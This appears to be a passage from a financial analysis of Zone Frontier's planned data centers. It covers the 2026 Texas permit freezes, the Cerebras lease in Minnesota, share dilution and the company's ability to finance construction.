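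A request for power is weak evidence that anyone will build a data center. Some requests are duplicates. Others come from developers that hope to sell a site once it has power, or that want enough power for the largest campus they can imagine in case they need it later. ERCOT doesn't believe the resulting forecasts. It blames them on data centers that apply too early, according to *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (Cobler, 2026).

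### The Texas data center freeze of 2026

Texas had two freezes in 2026. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had long courted the industry, ordered both while running for reelection.

The first concerned the grid. On August 3 Abbott told ERCOT and the commission to audit every data center in ERCOT's connection process before letting any proceed. The audit covers tax breaks, ownership, power and water use, and effects on neighbors. ERCOT paused the Batch Zero study and stopped approving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to start drawing grid power. Factories, other large users, and data centers below 75 MW could still connect.

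In the second freeze, on September 21, Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to issue no permits for data center projects until the reviews were complete. TCEQ handles air pollution permits and the stormwater permits that construction sites need. Its authority covers the whole state, so this freeze could affect a site near Amarillo that the first one didn't cover.

In October, two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, found that TCEQ's automated system was still clearing some construction permits despite the environmental freeze. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the agency suspended 17 approvals, shut the system down and asked for applications on paper. Abbott lost the election on November 3. His office notified TCEQ on November 13 that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community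 impacts, and the agency was issuing permits again by November 16.

By then ERCOT had collected responses from 433 of 465 projects but had not published its findings. It plans to report them on December 10 and discuss them with the commission a week later, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). In August, ERCOT said its separate pause on energization would last until it had verified the projects in Batch Zero. The report on that work is also due on December 10.

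The grid freeze was most expensive for nearly finished projects. ERCOT identified 17 data centers and cryptocurrency mines, with a combined eventual demand of 6,608 MW, that lacked only final approval and could otherwise have connected by the end of 2026. Their owners may have finished buildings, waiting tenants and interest to pay, but no power. A pause of a few months costs much less for a project still at the land stage.

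Estimates of the wider effect depend on which projects would have gone ahead anyway. The research firm BloombergNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is more than ten times the demand from large users already operating in March, so much of it would have been years away even without the audit. About 300 large data centers face possible delays, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

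### What the next governor intends

Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Abbott, takes office on January 19, 2027. She campaigned for an immediate moratorium on new data center approvals until the legislature passes "real protections". She told a local broadcaster that the moratorium would apply to "any new permits", so projects that already have permits may be exempt.

The laws she wants would make developers prove that households won't pay more for power or water. They would also end subsidies, ban nondisclosure agreements, require licensed union labor and give communities a say in where data centers are built. Since the election, she has said she doesn't hate data centers and wants a partnership with business. But analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen think a quick deal with developers has become less likely, because Abbott's late permits will harden Democrats' demands.

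It isn't clear how much she can do alone. Mesa notes that she can replace Abbott's directives and choose who chairs the utility commission and TCEQ, but she can nominate new commissioners only as seats open. The legislature meets from January 12, and most of the laws it passes in the spring would take effect on September 1. If she imposes a moratorium on her first day and keeps it until then, it will last more than seven months.

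Texas seems likely to repeal its sales tax exemption for large data centers, whatever happens to the moratorium. Since 2015, the exemption has covered much of what they buy, and 23 state senators from both parties support repeal. The state's sales tax is 6.25%, so without the exemption a tenant that bought $1 billion of chips could owe another $62.5 million. In a colocation building, the tenant would pay most of the added tax directly, but it could ask for lower rent or choose another state.

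### Gas plants as a way around the queue

A developer that can't wait for a grid connection can generate its own electricity, usually from natural gas. Aetheris and PowerBridge plan to do this in Texas. A campus with no grid connection is generally outside ERCOT's study process, but one that connects for backup or to sell spare power still needs approval from the utility and ERCOT. Sharing a site with an existing power plant brings further state review, because the data center could leave less of the plant's electricity for everyone else.

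Gas turbines need an air permit. The developer lists every turbine and emergency generator, calculates how much pollution each could emit, and applies for the permit that fits the total. A small plant may qualify for a standard permit with fixed conditions. A large one may need computer modeling of its pollution, a public comment period and an individual review, which can easily take a year. Neighbors may also be able to ask for a formal hearing.

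Bull and colleagues warn that a developer who buys turbines before deciding which permit to seek can end up needing a permit that takes longer, costs more or isn't available at all. But waiting to order can also delay a project, because manufacturers of large turbines have backlogs of several years.

SpaceX's proposed $24 billion data center at Starbase, in the Rio Grande Valley, shows that large companies consider this worth doing. The air permit for its gas plant was among the first that TCEQ approved after the freeze. The plant would have 35 turbines producing about 750 MW in total, an average of only 21 MW each. Small turbines are usually quicker to get than large ones, but they tend to burn more gas for the same amount of electricity.

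An on-site plant solves the timing problem for a smaller developer but makes financing harder, because the developer has to pay for a power station and a gas pipeline as well as a data center. A tenant will also want spare turbines in case some break down. Aetheris's planned gas plant would produce nearly twice as much power as its data center needs. At the same ratio, a 200 MW campus would need a 375 MW plant.

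### What counties can refuse, and what neighbors want

Texas counties have little power to block a data center. They can act only where state law gives them authority, and unlike cities, they generally can't zone land. Hill County, between Fort Worth and Waco, adopted a moratorium on data centers and later rescinded it. A county can still review how a developer divides up land, manages drainage and connects to local roads. It can also refuse to offer property tax breaks, which may be its best bargaining tool.

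Local groundwater districts regulate wells in much of Texas, and their rules may matter as much as state permits. A developer can use less water by cooling with air or by recirculating the same water, but air cooling generally takes more electricity.

Residents in both parties have objected to data centers mainly because of water shortages, grid reliability, and pollution and noise from gas generators. Critics add that the buildings employ relatively few people once construction ends. Many residents also object to having no say, especially when nondisclosure agreements keep a project secret until the developer has the land. Opposition extends beyond Texas. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and 40 of the results favored restrictions or went against development.

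Developers reply that they bring investment and that the country needs the computing capacity. Cottrell, one of the Seyfarth Shaw lawyers, argues that Americans should also ask what would happen to security and competitiveness without it. Developers also complain about the cost of new rules, such as the "ride-through" standard, which requires large users to stay connected when the grid's voltage dips briefly. If many data centers switched to backup power at once, the sudden drop in demand could destabilize the grid. An industry representative who opposes the rule told E&E News, in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, that compliance would cost $500,000 to $1 million a megawatt. At that rate, compliance for 200 MW would cost $100 million to $200 million.

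Senate Bill 6 partly addresses the complaint about electricity bills by making large users contribute to the cost of their connections and put money at risk before anyone builds lines for them. It does much less about noise, water or location. Residents have reason to take those complaints to the governor and the legislature, because their county can rarely act on them.

### What is known about power for Zone Frontier's Texas sites

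Zone Frontier's summary of the Potter County lease does not mention a power supply, so the company would probably have to buy power from Southwestern Public Service, the utility that agreed to supply Fermi America. Zone Frontier might have to wait for new power plants or lines, or build its own gas plant, because a 200 MW campus would need about as much power as the utility has already promised Fermi.

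The July campus can realistically reach its target of 200 MW by 2029 on ERCOT's grid only if the project is already in Batch Zero. Zone Frontier announced the deal on July 9, one day before the first of the two deadlines, so if the project is in Batch Zero, an earlier developer almost certainly completed the qualifying study. A project in the next batch could get its first power at the end of 2029 if everything went well, but would be unlikely to have all 200 MW by then.

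The payment schedule is less flexible. The first $100 million is due just before April 9, 2027, when ERCOT's Batch Zero results are due. Even if the project is in that batch, the company may have to pay before it knows how much power the site will get or in which year. The payment would also fall due about ten weeks after Hinojosa takes office, possibly during a moratorium on the permits the campus needs.

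## What is the Minnesota campus, and what is the Cerebras contract worth?

The Minnesota campus is further along than either Texas project because it has a customer and some electricity. Cerebras Systems, an AI chip company, has agreed to rent the whole campus for ten years for about $800 million, or about $80 million a year. Zone Frontier expects to own a little under 80% of the project, so its share would be at most $64 million a year before construction and operating costs. Zone Frontier has also valued the contract at more than $3 billion, but most of that is rent from two renewals that Cerebras can decline and that would probably run into the 2050s.

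### The site and its owners

Zone Frontier announced the contract in late July 2026, when it was still called CleanCore. *CleanCore Signs AI Data Center Deal With Cerebras* (Shah, 2026), a summary for investors, reports that about 20 MW of the site's planned 55 MW of utility power was already energized. Electricity was therefore available at the site, but the building, cooling and backup generators may not have been ready for computers.

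Still, the 20 MW is an advantage, because a new campus in Texas might not get its first megawatt until the end of 2029. If cooling and losses take the same share of power as they would at the full campus, 20 MW would support about 14.5 MW of computers. At the contract's average rate, those would bring in about $29 million a year. Zone Frontier expects its first revenue in the first quarter of 2027, and the most plausible way to get it is to open part of the campus on the existing power. Earning the full $80 million a year would require the other 35 MW.

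A site that has live power before it opens has often been used before, perhaps as a factory or a bitcoin mine. The company's June 8 filing, reproduced by financialreports.eu, allows for converting existing buildings as well as constructing new ones. A conversion can save years on the grid connection, but an old building may need new cooling, wiring and backup power before it can hold AI computers. The company disclosed a letter of intent for a Midwestern data center the same day, probably for this project, since the Cerebras contract followed about seven weeks later.

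Partners would own the remaining fifth or so of the project, so Zone Frontier's future reported revenue could overstate its own share. A company that controls a project normally reports all of the project's revenue, then subtracts the other owners' portion of the profit further down the income statement. A year of full rent could therefore appear as $80 million of revenue, although about $16 million of it would correspond to the partners' stake.

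The best-documented step since July is a $100 million share sale. CleanCore Solutions (2026) announced on August 10 that it would spend the proceeds mainly on AI infrastructure, including the Minnesota project, and on general expenses. That release didn't reserve a fixed sum for Minnesota, but three days later the company presented the sale as an advance for the Minnesota campus in the headline of a shareholder update. The West Texas campus needs a separate $100 million by the first quarter of 2027.

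### What each side supplies

Under the colocation agreement, Cerebras will install computers built around unusually large chips. Most chipmakers cut a silicon wafer, a disc about the size of a dinner plate, into dozens of chips, but Cerebras makes one chip from nearly the whole wafer. Data travels shorter distances on it than between separate chips, which helps the company run AI models very quickly. Each computer also gives off a lot of heat in a small space, so the landlord's cooling system has to suit these machines.

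Cerebras is responsible for delivering its machines on time. The company told investors in August that it expected to increase manufacturing capacity more than tenfold in 2026, according to StorageNewsletter (2026). It also said that it doesn't use high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component that many other AI chips need. If the machines arrived late, Cerebras would normally still owe rent on a finished building.

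Rent in contracts like this usually starts when the landlord hands over space that has passed its tests. For these tests, engineers connect large electric heaters in place of the computers, run them at full power, and then cut the grid supply to see whether the backup system takes over. A campus can open in stages, with rent starting on each part as the tenant accepts it.

A landlord that delivers late usually collects no rent during the delay, and it may owe the tenant a credit, such as a day or two of free rent for each day of delay. After a longer delay, commonly several months, the tenant can often cancel. The only date in Shah's summary is the target for first revenue, which is a forecast for investors. The date on which Cerebras could cancel matters more, and it could be much later than that target or uncomfortably close to it.

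A month's delay to the whole campus would postpone about $6.7 million of rent, almost twice the cleaning business's fiscal 2026 sales. If the ten-year term begins only at handover, Zone Frontier would collect that money in 2037 instead, but it would still owe its lenders interest during the delay.

Once the computers are running, a tenant can usually terminate for repeated or long outages, and a landlord can terminate if the tenant stops paying. It would be more worrying if Cerebras could leave early for any reason, because ten years of promised rent would become a shorter commitment plus an exit fee. A lender would probably count only the minimum Cerebras had to pay.

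### How the rent compares

The contract averages $2 million a year for each megawatt of critical IT load, or about $167 a month for each kilowatt. That is 20% more than Applied Digital, an established Dallas data center developer, will receive under a lease it signed in April 2026. Construction Owners' *Applied Digital Secures $7.5B Hyperscaler Lease for 430 MW AI Data Center* (2026) reports that a large American cloud company will rent 300 MW for about 15 years. Cerebras pays considerably more to Digi Power X, another small listed company, for a campus in Columbiana, Alabama. That contract is worth about $1.1 billion for 40 MW over ten years, according to Parameter, a financial news site.

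| Landlord | Tenant | Size and term | Total rent | Average per kilowatt a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone Frontier, Minnesota | Cerebras | 40 MW, 10 years | $800 million | $167 |
| Digi Power X, Alabama | Cerebras | 40 MW, 10 years | $1.1 billion | $229 |
| Applied Digital, Delta Forge 1 | Large cloud company | 300 MW, about 15 years | $7.5 billion | $139 |
| Giga Energy, Texas | AI cloud company | 60 MW, 10 years | $1 billion | $139 |

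Applied Digital has good reasons to charge less than Zone Frontier. Its tenant is investment-grade, meaning credit rating agencies consider it unlikely to default, and a developer can borrow more cheaply against rent from such a tenant. The lease is also five years longer. A 300 MW campus can spread the cost of its substation, staff and security over far more computers than a 40 MW one.

The Alabama contract is harder to explain, because Digi Power X would collect $300 million more from the same tenant for the same size and term. If the two contracts cover the same things, Zone Frontier got a much worse price, but they may well cover different things. The June filing mentions both "powered shell" buildings, which are bare buildings with electricity that the tenant fits out itself, and "turnkey" buildings, which are ready for the tenant's machines. A turnkey building costs the landlord much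 more and rents for much more.

Electricity could distort the comparison further. Tenants in large data centers usually pay for their own power, and landlords usually leave it out of the announced contract value, but not every announcement does so. If the Minnesota campus drew its full 55 MW all year at an assumed price of 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, the bill would be nearly $34 million a year. If the $800 million included electricity, about 42% of it would go to the utility, and the rent itself would fall to about $96 a month for each kilowatt.

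The averages also don't show how the payments would change over time. Most long leases raise the rent by a fixed percentage each year, so the rent is lowest in the early years, when a new developer needs money most. With annual increases of 2%, Cerebras would pay about $73 million in the first full year and $87 million in the tenth.

### Why $800 million of rent is not $800 million of profit

New data centers commonly cost at least $10 million a megawatt to build, even without the chips. The example below uses that figure for a 40 MW campus. It also assumes that the owner spends 15% of the rent on staff, maintenance, insurance and property tax, borrows $300 million at 10% interest, and repays the loan in equal parts over ten years.

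| Invented example | Millions of dollars over ten years |
|---|---|
| Rent | 800 |
| Running costs | −120 |
| Construction | −400 |
| Interest | −165 |
| Left before income tax | 115 |
| Zone Frontier's portion, at 80% | 92 |

Zone Frontier would make about $9 million a year in this case, a ninth of the headline rent. It would still own most of a ten-year-old data center, which could be worth a great deal if Cerebras stayed or another tenant wanted it.

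The project's profit depends heavily on the construction cost. At $13 million a megawatt, well within the range for new AI data centers, construction would cost another $120 million and the project would lose $5 million over the ten years. Converting an existing building could bring the cost below $10 million a megawatt and make the project much more profitable. A lower interest rate would also help, as would a cheaper building design if Cerebras accepted it.

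The contract is valuable to Zone Frontier mainly because it makes it possible to finance the project. A company worth about $25 million would do very well to earn $9 million a year from one campus. But it would first have to raise its portion of the construction cost, without giving most of the benefit to new shareholders, and finish the campus.

### The $3 billion headline

The larger figure adds two renewals to the first ten years. The first term is worth about $800 million, so the renewals must account for at least $2.2 billion. Shah doesn't say how long the renewals would last, but comparing the rent implied by different lengths narrows the possibilities.

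| Length of each renewal | Average rent during the renewals | Per kilowatt a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $220 million a year | $458 |
| 10 years | $110 million a year | $229 |

For the total to reach $3 billion with five-year renewals, Cerebras would have to pay nearly three times its original average rent, which would take steady increases of almost 11% a year for twenty years. With ten-year renewals, increases of only 2.1% a year would be enough, and 2% to 3% is normal in long leases. The renewals are therefore probably ten years each, in which case the $3 billion headline figure covers thirty years of rent, from 2027 to about 2057.

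The same reasoning fits the Alabama contract. Its value rises from $1.1 billion to as much as $2.5 billion with renewals, and annual increases of about 2.4% would produce the extra $1.4 billion in ten more years. Zone Frontier's deal is smaller than the Alabama one, but its headline figure is larger, apparently because it includes twenty more years of hypothetical rent instead of ten.

Rent in the distant future is also worth much less than rent today. Investors in a risky project might want a return of 10% a year, and at that rate a dollar due in twenty years is worth about 15 cents now. With annual increases of 2.1%, the rent from both renewals would be worth roughly $340 million at the start of the contract, even if Cerebras were certain to renew, compared with about $480 million for the first ten years.

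Cerebras might not renew, and having the choice favors Cerebras. Suppose the contract fixes the renewal rent in advance. If data center space is scarce in 2037 and the market rent is higher, Cerebras can stay at the fixed rent. If there is a glut, it can leave or threaten to leave to negotiate a lower rent. Zone Frontier would lose something in either case. Renewing at market rent would be fairer to Zone Frontier, but nobody can know today how much that would bring in.

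There's a reasonable case for expecting at least one renewal, because moving 40 MW of computers is expensive and disruptive, and sites with a working grid connection may be even scarcer in 2037 than they are now. But Cerebras will have replaced its machines by then, perhaps more than once, and the newer ones may need more power or different cooling than the building can provide. Since renewal is uncertain, the figure to use in judging the company is $800 million, which excludes any renewal.

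### Cerebras as a tenant

Cerebras sells computing as a service as well as chips, so it rents data centers to house the machines it runs for customers. Its most important customer is probably OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to use 750 MW of Cerebras's computing power in stages through 2028, in a deal worth more than $10 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026).

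This makes Cerebras a keen tenant. In July, Cerebras (2026) announced plans for 200 MW in Europe by the end of 2027, some of it for OpenAI. It has since taken 165 MW in Mikkeli, Finland, which may be part of that total. w.media's *Cerebras and Compute Nordic Finland announce new 165 MW AI data center* (2026) reports that the first 50 MW there is under construction. Cerebras's commitments in Finland last seven years each, so Zone Frontier did well to get a ten-year one.

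But the Minnesota campus is a small part of these plans, equal to about 5% of the capacity OpenAI ordered, and Cerebras could manage without it. Cerebras is also due to receive the Alabama campus at about the same time. Digi Power X plans to finish the first phase there by December 15, 2026, and to have the whole campus running in the first quarter of 2027. If Zone Frontier fell far behind and Cerebras had the right to cancel, Cerebras might have somewhere else to put the machines.

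Digi Power X has a head start as a landlord. It bought the Alabama property, which has about 160,000 square feet of offices and warehouse, for $2.75 million in 2022, and it owns and operates three other data center sites in the same town, according to Baxtel, a data center directory. Cerebras is evidently willing to sign with small companies, so its signature isn't strong evidence that Zone Frontier can deliver. Cerebras probably cares most about who can offer power soon, and its contracts may leave the landlord with most of the cost if the power comes late.

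The contract depends on Cerebras, a young chip company, being able to pay for ten years. Cerebras has depended heavily on single customers before. In the first half of 2024, 87% of its revenue came from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, according to the prospectus it filed that year. Business from OpenAI has made Cerebras less dependent on G42, but it now risks becoming dependent on OpenAI instead. Cerebras is trying to widen its business. StorageNewsletter reports that it is working with the chipmaker AMD and has a closer partnership with Amazon's cloud division, AWS. It also lists support for an OpenAI model among the quarter's main achievements.

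The OpenAI deal may not last as long as Cerebras's lease. At $10 billion for 750 MW, the deal is worth about $13 million a megawatt. At the Minnesota rate, Cerebras would spend that much on rent alone in less than seven years, and it also has to pay for chips, electricity and staff. The comparison is rough because the deal is worth more than $10 billion and the two companies may count megawatts differently. Even so, Cerebras will almost certainly need OpenAI to renew, or other customers to replace it, well before a ten-year lease ends.

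If OpenAI cut its spending in a downturn, Cerebras would have less money coming in but would still owe rent to Zone Frontier, as well as in Alabama and Finland. Other AI companies would probably have spare space too, so a replacement tenant might pay much less than $167 a kilowatt. Zone Frontier has no second tenant in Minnesota to soften the loss. Applied Digital is better protected because it has three very large tenants, and investment-grade companies back more than half of its $23 billion in contracted rent.

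A guarantee from the tenant's parent company would reduce this risk. Large companies often sign leases through subsidiaries with few assets, so landlords want the parent to promise payment. Landlords may also ask for a cash deposit or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the tenant doesn't. A letter of credit for one year's rent would give Zone Frontier $80 million and some time to find another tenant. Without a parent guarantee, a lease signed by such a subsidiary could be worth very little in a crisis, even if the parent were financially healthy.

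### Minnesota's rules

Minnesota is a somewhat easier place than Texas to build a data center of this size. The project avoids ERCOT's queue and Senate Bill 6, and at 55 MW it falls below the threshold for the strictest parts of Minnesota's 2025 data center law. That law charges sites that demand 100 MW or more a fee of $2 million to $5 million a year, so Zone Frontier could nearly double the campus's power demand before the fee applied.

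The same law keeps a sales tax exemption for computing equipment and software at data centers that invest enough. Minnesota's sales tax is 6.875%, so the exemption would save almost $69 million on $1 billion of chips. Cerebras buys the machines, so it would get most of the benefit, which probably helped make the state attractive to it. Texas may soon be less competitive, because most of its state senators now want to repeal a similar exemption.

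Minnesota no longer exempts data centers' electricity from state tax. At the 7-cent price assumed above, the tax on a full year's power for the campus would be about $2.3 million. Which side pays depends on the contract. Over ten years, the total would be large enough to matter to a landlord with thin profits.

A data center in Minnesota generally has to buy power from whichever utility serves its area, so Zone Frontier can't switch suppliers if the remaining 35 MW is late or expensive. State law also requires utilities to supply only carbon-free electricity by 2040, partway through the first Cerebras renewal. Utilities may pass the cost of complying on to their customers.

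Which water rules apply depends on how the campus cools its computers. Anyone who takes more than 10,000 gallons a day or a million gallons a year from a well, lake or river needs a state permit. The 2025 law adds an earlier review for data centers that expect to use more than 100 million gallons a year. In a state with long, cold winters, a 40 MW campus that recirculates its water could stay far below that. If it buys water from a city, the city needs the permit and has to decide whether it has enough to spare.

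Local governments have much more power over data centers in Minnesota than in Texas. Minnesota cities and counties can zone land, attach conditions to permits, and stop new development for a year while they study it. They are also under pressure to use these powers. MPR News' *Data centers in Minnesota* describes a growing backlash against giant data centers, in which some residents argue that the centers will harm property values and quality of life.

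Zone Frontier's campus is small compared with the projects that have caused most of the anger, and reusing an existing site would give neighbors less to object to than building on farmland. The backup generators could still be a problem because they are loud, the owner has to test them regularly, and they need air permits if they are large enough. If the campus needs new local approval for the generators or for the other 35 MW, a one-year moratorium would push the full rent from Cerebras into 2028.

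## Can Zone Frontier pay for its projects?

Zone Frontier has probably raised most of the money it needs to put into the Minnesota campus, but the campus also needs a loan of roughly $260 million to $380 million. To make the first West Texas payment as well, the company would have to raise about $85 million to $113 million more by the end of March 2027, which is three to four times what the company was worth in November.

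### The accounts and the going-concern warning

Zone Frontier reported revenue of $3.41 million and a net loss of $174 million in its latest annual accounts, for the year ended June 30, 2026. Those accounts are a poor guide to what it can spend now. Six weeks after the year ended, the company sold $100 million of new shares and warrants, and it has also sold its cleaning business and most of its Dogecoin.

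Zone Frontier seems to have very little ordinary debt. The $800,000 note to Sanzonate Europe was probably part of the sale of the cleaning business, which included the subsidiary that owed it. Having so little debt should help in talks with lenders, who don't like to compete with earlier creditors for repayment.

The company gave its going-concern warning in June, before the August share sale. American accounting rules require managers to consider whether a company can pay what it will owe in the year after it issues its accounts. In June the company had a cleaning business that was losing money, shrinking Dogecoin holdings and no data center income, so the warning was reasonable.

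The August money would keep a small head office running for years. Whether it removes the doubt depends mostly on the $100 million for West Texas, which is due within a year of the annual accounts. Managers have to count that sum if the contract obliges Zone Frontier to pay it, but they may not have to if the company can withdraw and lose only its stake in the campus.

### The August 2026 offering

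Lucosky Brookman (2026), the law firm that advised the company on its August share sale, describes an offering of up to $100 million of Class B shares at $0.25 each. At that price, $100 million buys 400 million shares. Some investors took pre-funded warrants instead, and every buyer also received common warrants. Whale Alert reports that the company completed the full $100 million offering.

As in the Dogecoin fundraising, the buyer of a pre-funded warrant pays almost the full share price upfront. Investment funds often prefer these warrants to shares because owning more than 5% or 10% of a company triggers extra disclosure rules, and holding unused warrants generally lets them stay below those limits.

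A common warrant gives an investor the right to buy another share later at a fixed price, called the exercise price. The investor uses it only if the shares trade above that price, so it costs them nothing if the company does badly. Companies add common warrants to an offering to make it more attractive, and small companies with falling share prices often have to.

The common warrants could bring in more money, but probably not soon. Lucosky Brookman doesn't give their exercise price or say how many came with each share. If each share came with one warrant at $0.25, the company would receive another $100 million if investors exercised them all. But investors would have no reason to pay $0.25 while the shares trade for less, and by early September the price was about $0.15, according to Hargreaves Lansdown.

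By then the new investors had lost about 40% of their money on paper in three weeks. Hargreaves Lansdown lists 502.09 million shares and a market value of $75.82 million, less than the $100 million the company had just raised. Investors seldom value a company below its cash unless they expect it to spend the money badly or to owe more than its accounts show. They may also have been allowing for the common warrants, which limit other shareholders' gains if the price recovers.

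### What happened to an earlier shareholder

The table follows an investor who owned 139,000 Class B shares, or 1% of the total, just before the Dogecoin fundraising of September 2025. It counts pre-funded warrants as shares, because their holders have already paid for them. The last row assumes one common warrant for each share in the August offering.

| | Shares and pre-funded warrants | The investor's stake |
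|---|---|---|
| Before September 2025 | 13.9 million | 1% |
| After the Dogecoin fundraising | 189 million | 0.074% |
| After the August 2026 offering | 589 million | 0.024% |
| If holders also used every common warrant | 989 million | 0.014% |

The August offering alone cut every existing stake by about two-thirds. A smaller stake can still be worth more if the company becomes richer. But the company spent the proceeds of its first fundraising on coins that lost most of their value, and at the price set in the second, all the earlier shares and pre-funded warrants together were worth only about $47 million.

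The total of 589 million is also higher than the 502 million shares on the market in early September. Unless the company had bought back shares, investors still held pre-funded warrants for at least 87 million more. Published market values normally leave out these warrants, so they slightly understate what the company is worth at its share price.

### The reverse split

Zone Frontier's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value between September and November 11, even though the quoted price rose from $0.15 to $3.31. The price rose because the company carried out a 1-for-60 reverse split in October, which replaced every 60 old shares with one new share. Prices from before the split have to be multiplied by 60 to be compared with current ones, so the September price is equivalent to $9.00.

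| | Price at the time | Price per new share |
|---|---|---|
| First public offering, 2024 | $4.00 | $240 |
| Dogecoin fundraising, September 2025 | $1.00 | $60 |
| August 2026 offering | $0.25 | $15 |
| Early September 2026 | $0.15 | $9 |
| November 6, 2026 | $3.08 | $3.08 |
| November 11, 2026 | $3.31 | $3.31 |

The August investors had lost 78% by November 11, not counting the value of their common warrants. The investor with 139,000 old shares would have about 2,317 new ones, worth roughly $7,700. If the common warrants had an exercise price of $0.25, that price would normally become $15 after the split. The shares would then have to rise more than fourfold before the warrants were worth exercising.

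Zone Frontier probably split its shares to keep its place on the exchange. Manatt's *SEC Approves NYSE American $0.25 Minimum Trading Price Rule* (2026) explains that, from July 1, 2027, the exchange will suspend and begin delisting any stock that closes below $0.25 on even one day. The SEC approved the rule on August 14, a day after CleanCore expected to close its offering at $0.25 a share. The exchange had first proposed to start on October 1, 2026, so a company planning its response over the summer had reason to hurry.

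A 1-for-2 split would have lifted a $0.15 share to $0.30, just above the new minimum. After a 1-for-60 split, the shares would have to fall more than 90% from their November 11 price to reach $0.25. A larger split can also make room for new shares. A company can issue only as many shares as its charter allows, and a reverse split often reduces the number outstanding without lowering that limit.

### The $750 million share program

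Zone Frontier also has an at-the-market program for selling up to $750 million of shares. In such a program, a company's brokers sell new shares on the exchange in small amounts at market prices. The company decides when to sell and can set a minimum price. It doesn't have to offer buyers a discount or warrants, but it can't know in advance how much it will raise.

Lucosky Brookman names the brokers as Cantor Fitzgerald and Curvature Securities, which also worked on the August offering. The program is probably older than that offering, because its stated purposes include expanding the cleaning business and the Dogecoin strategy, both of which the company said in June it would leave.

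The company doesn't seem to have used the program much since early September. It had 502.09 million shares then, equal to about 8.37 million post-split shares, and it had about 8.5 million after the split. Even at $9 each, the roughly 130,000 additional shares would have raised only about $1.2 million, and some may have come from pre-funded warrants or from rounding up small holdings in the split. Sales before the August offering could have been larger.

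The $750 million program is too large for the company to use in full. At the November 11 price, Zone Frontier was worth about $28 million, so the program is nearly 27 times the company's value. Trading volume also limits how much stock the brokers can sell. On November 6, investors traded about $2 million of the shares. If new shares made up a tenth of that, the company would raise about $205,000 a day. At that rate, it would raise about $16 million between early December and the end of March, and raising $100 million would take almost two years.

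An SEC rule could reduce this further. At-the-market programs normally depend on Form S-3, a short registration that lets established companies sell shares quickly. A company whose publicly held shares are worth less than $75 million can generally use the form to sell only a third of those shares' value in any twelve months. For Zone Frontier, that would be about $9 million at its November value.

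The SEC tests a company's size when the company files its annual report. In early September, Zone Frontier's market value was almost exactly $75 million, the threshold for the test. The test excludes insiders' shares but allows a company to use a share price from the previous 60 days, so Zone Frontier could have passed or failed. A company that fails can still register shares on a longer form, but this takes more time and alerts investors that a large sale is coming.

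### What the Minnesota campus could cost

Zone Frontier describes $140 million of equity for Minnesota as funded or committed. Equity is the owners' own money, which they lose first if a project fails. The company's wording doesn't show how much of the $140 million is already in hand (funded) and how much is only promised (committed).

The August offering and the Dogecoin sale together brought in $133.4 million. If brokers and lawyers took a fairly typical $6 million of the August money, about $127 million was left. The company must then be counting on at least $13 million from other sources, perhaps cash it already had or contributions from its partners, who are to own about a fifth of the project.

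A project by the Dallas developer Applied Digital gives a rough guide to construction costs. Louisiana Economic Development's *Central Louisiana Secures $3.6 Billion Applied Digital AI Factory Campus* announces what is probably Delta Forge 1, where the company has leased out 300 MW. If so, the $3.6 billion campus will cost about $12 million per megawatt of critical IT load.

Minnesota could cost more per megawatt than that estimate, because a campus seven times as large gets better prices on equipment and spreads the cost of a substation over more computers. It could also cost less, because Zone Frontier may be converting an existing building and part of its power supply is already live. The table uses $12 million a megawatt as the middle case, with $10 million and $13 million as the low and high cases.

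| Minnesota, 40 MW of critical IT load | $10 million a MW | $12 million a MW | $13 million a MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $400 million | $480 million | $520 million |
| Equity funded or committed | $140 million | $140 million | $140 million |
| Debt left to raise | $260 million | $340 million | $380 million |
| Debt as a share of the cost | 65% | 71% | 73% |

These are normal proportions for a data center with a tenant. The table leaves out interest during construction, which could add about $17 million in the middle case if the company borrowed the money steadily over a year at 10%.

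Zone Frontier might not need the whole loan to open the first part of the campus. The site's live power could support 14.5 MW of computers. At $10 million a megawatt, space for them would cost $145 million, slightly more than the equity. The company could then borrow much more easily to build the rest, because it would have a working building and a paying tenant. But this would use nearly all of its money in Minnesota just before the West Texas payment is due.

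### What lenders want

Project-level debt is usually the cheapest way to fund a data center. The developer sets up a separate company to own the building, hold the tenant's contract and take out the loan. If the project fails, the lender can seize the project but generally can't pursue the rest of the developer's business. Lenders therefore check each project closely before they commit.

Lenders look first at the tenant. The ten-year Cerebras contract is long enough for Zone Frontier to repay a loan, but lenders would prefer an investment-grade tenant, so they may charge more interest or lend less.

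Lenders also want the owners' money to go in first, so the owners can't easily abandon a half-finished building. They usually ask for a fixed price from an experienced builder, firm dates for power, and a reserve for delays. A developer often has to promise to pay any extra costs until the building works. That promise doesn't protect a lender much when it comes from a company worth $28 million, so Zone Frontier may need a larger reserve or a financially stronger partner to back the promise.

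Finally, lenders compare a project's income with its loan payments. After running costs of 15%, as in the earlier example, the Minnesota rent would leave an average of $68 million a year. A lender might want this income to be at least 1.3 times the yearly payments, which would limit them to about $52 million. At 10% interest over ten years, those payments could repay a loan of about $321 million.

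| Middle case, $12 million a MW | 10% interest | 8% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Loan needed | $340 million | $340 million |
| Largest loan the rent supports | $321 million | $351 million |
| Shortfall or surplus | $19 million short | $11 million over |

The Minnesota project is therefore close to its borrowing limit. At 10% interest, the equity and the largest loan together would cover construction at up to about $11.5 million a megawatt. Above that price, Zone Frontier would have to put in more of its own money or find a lender that would accept a thinner margin. A lender could also let the company refinance part of the loan after ten years instead of repaying it all, but only if the lender believed the building would still have a tenant.

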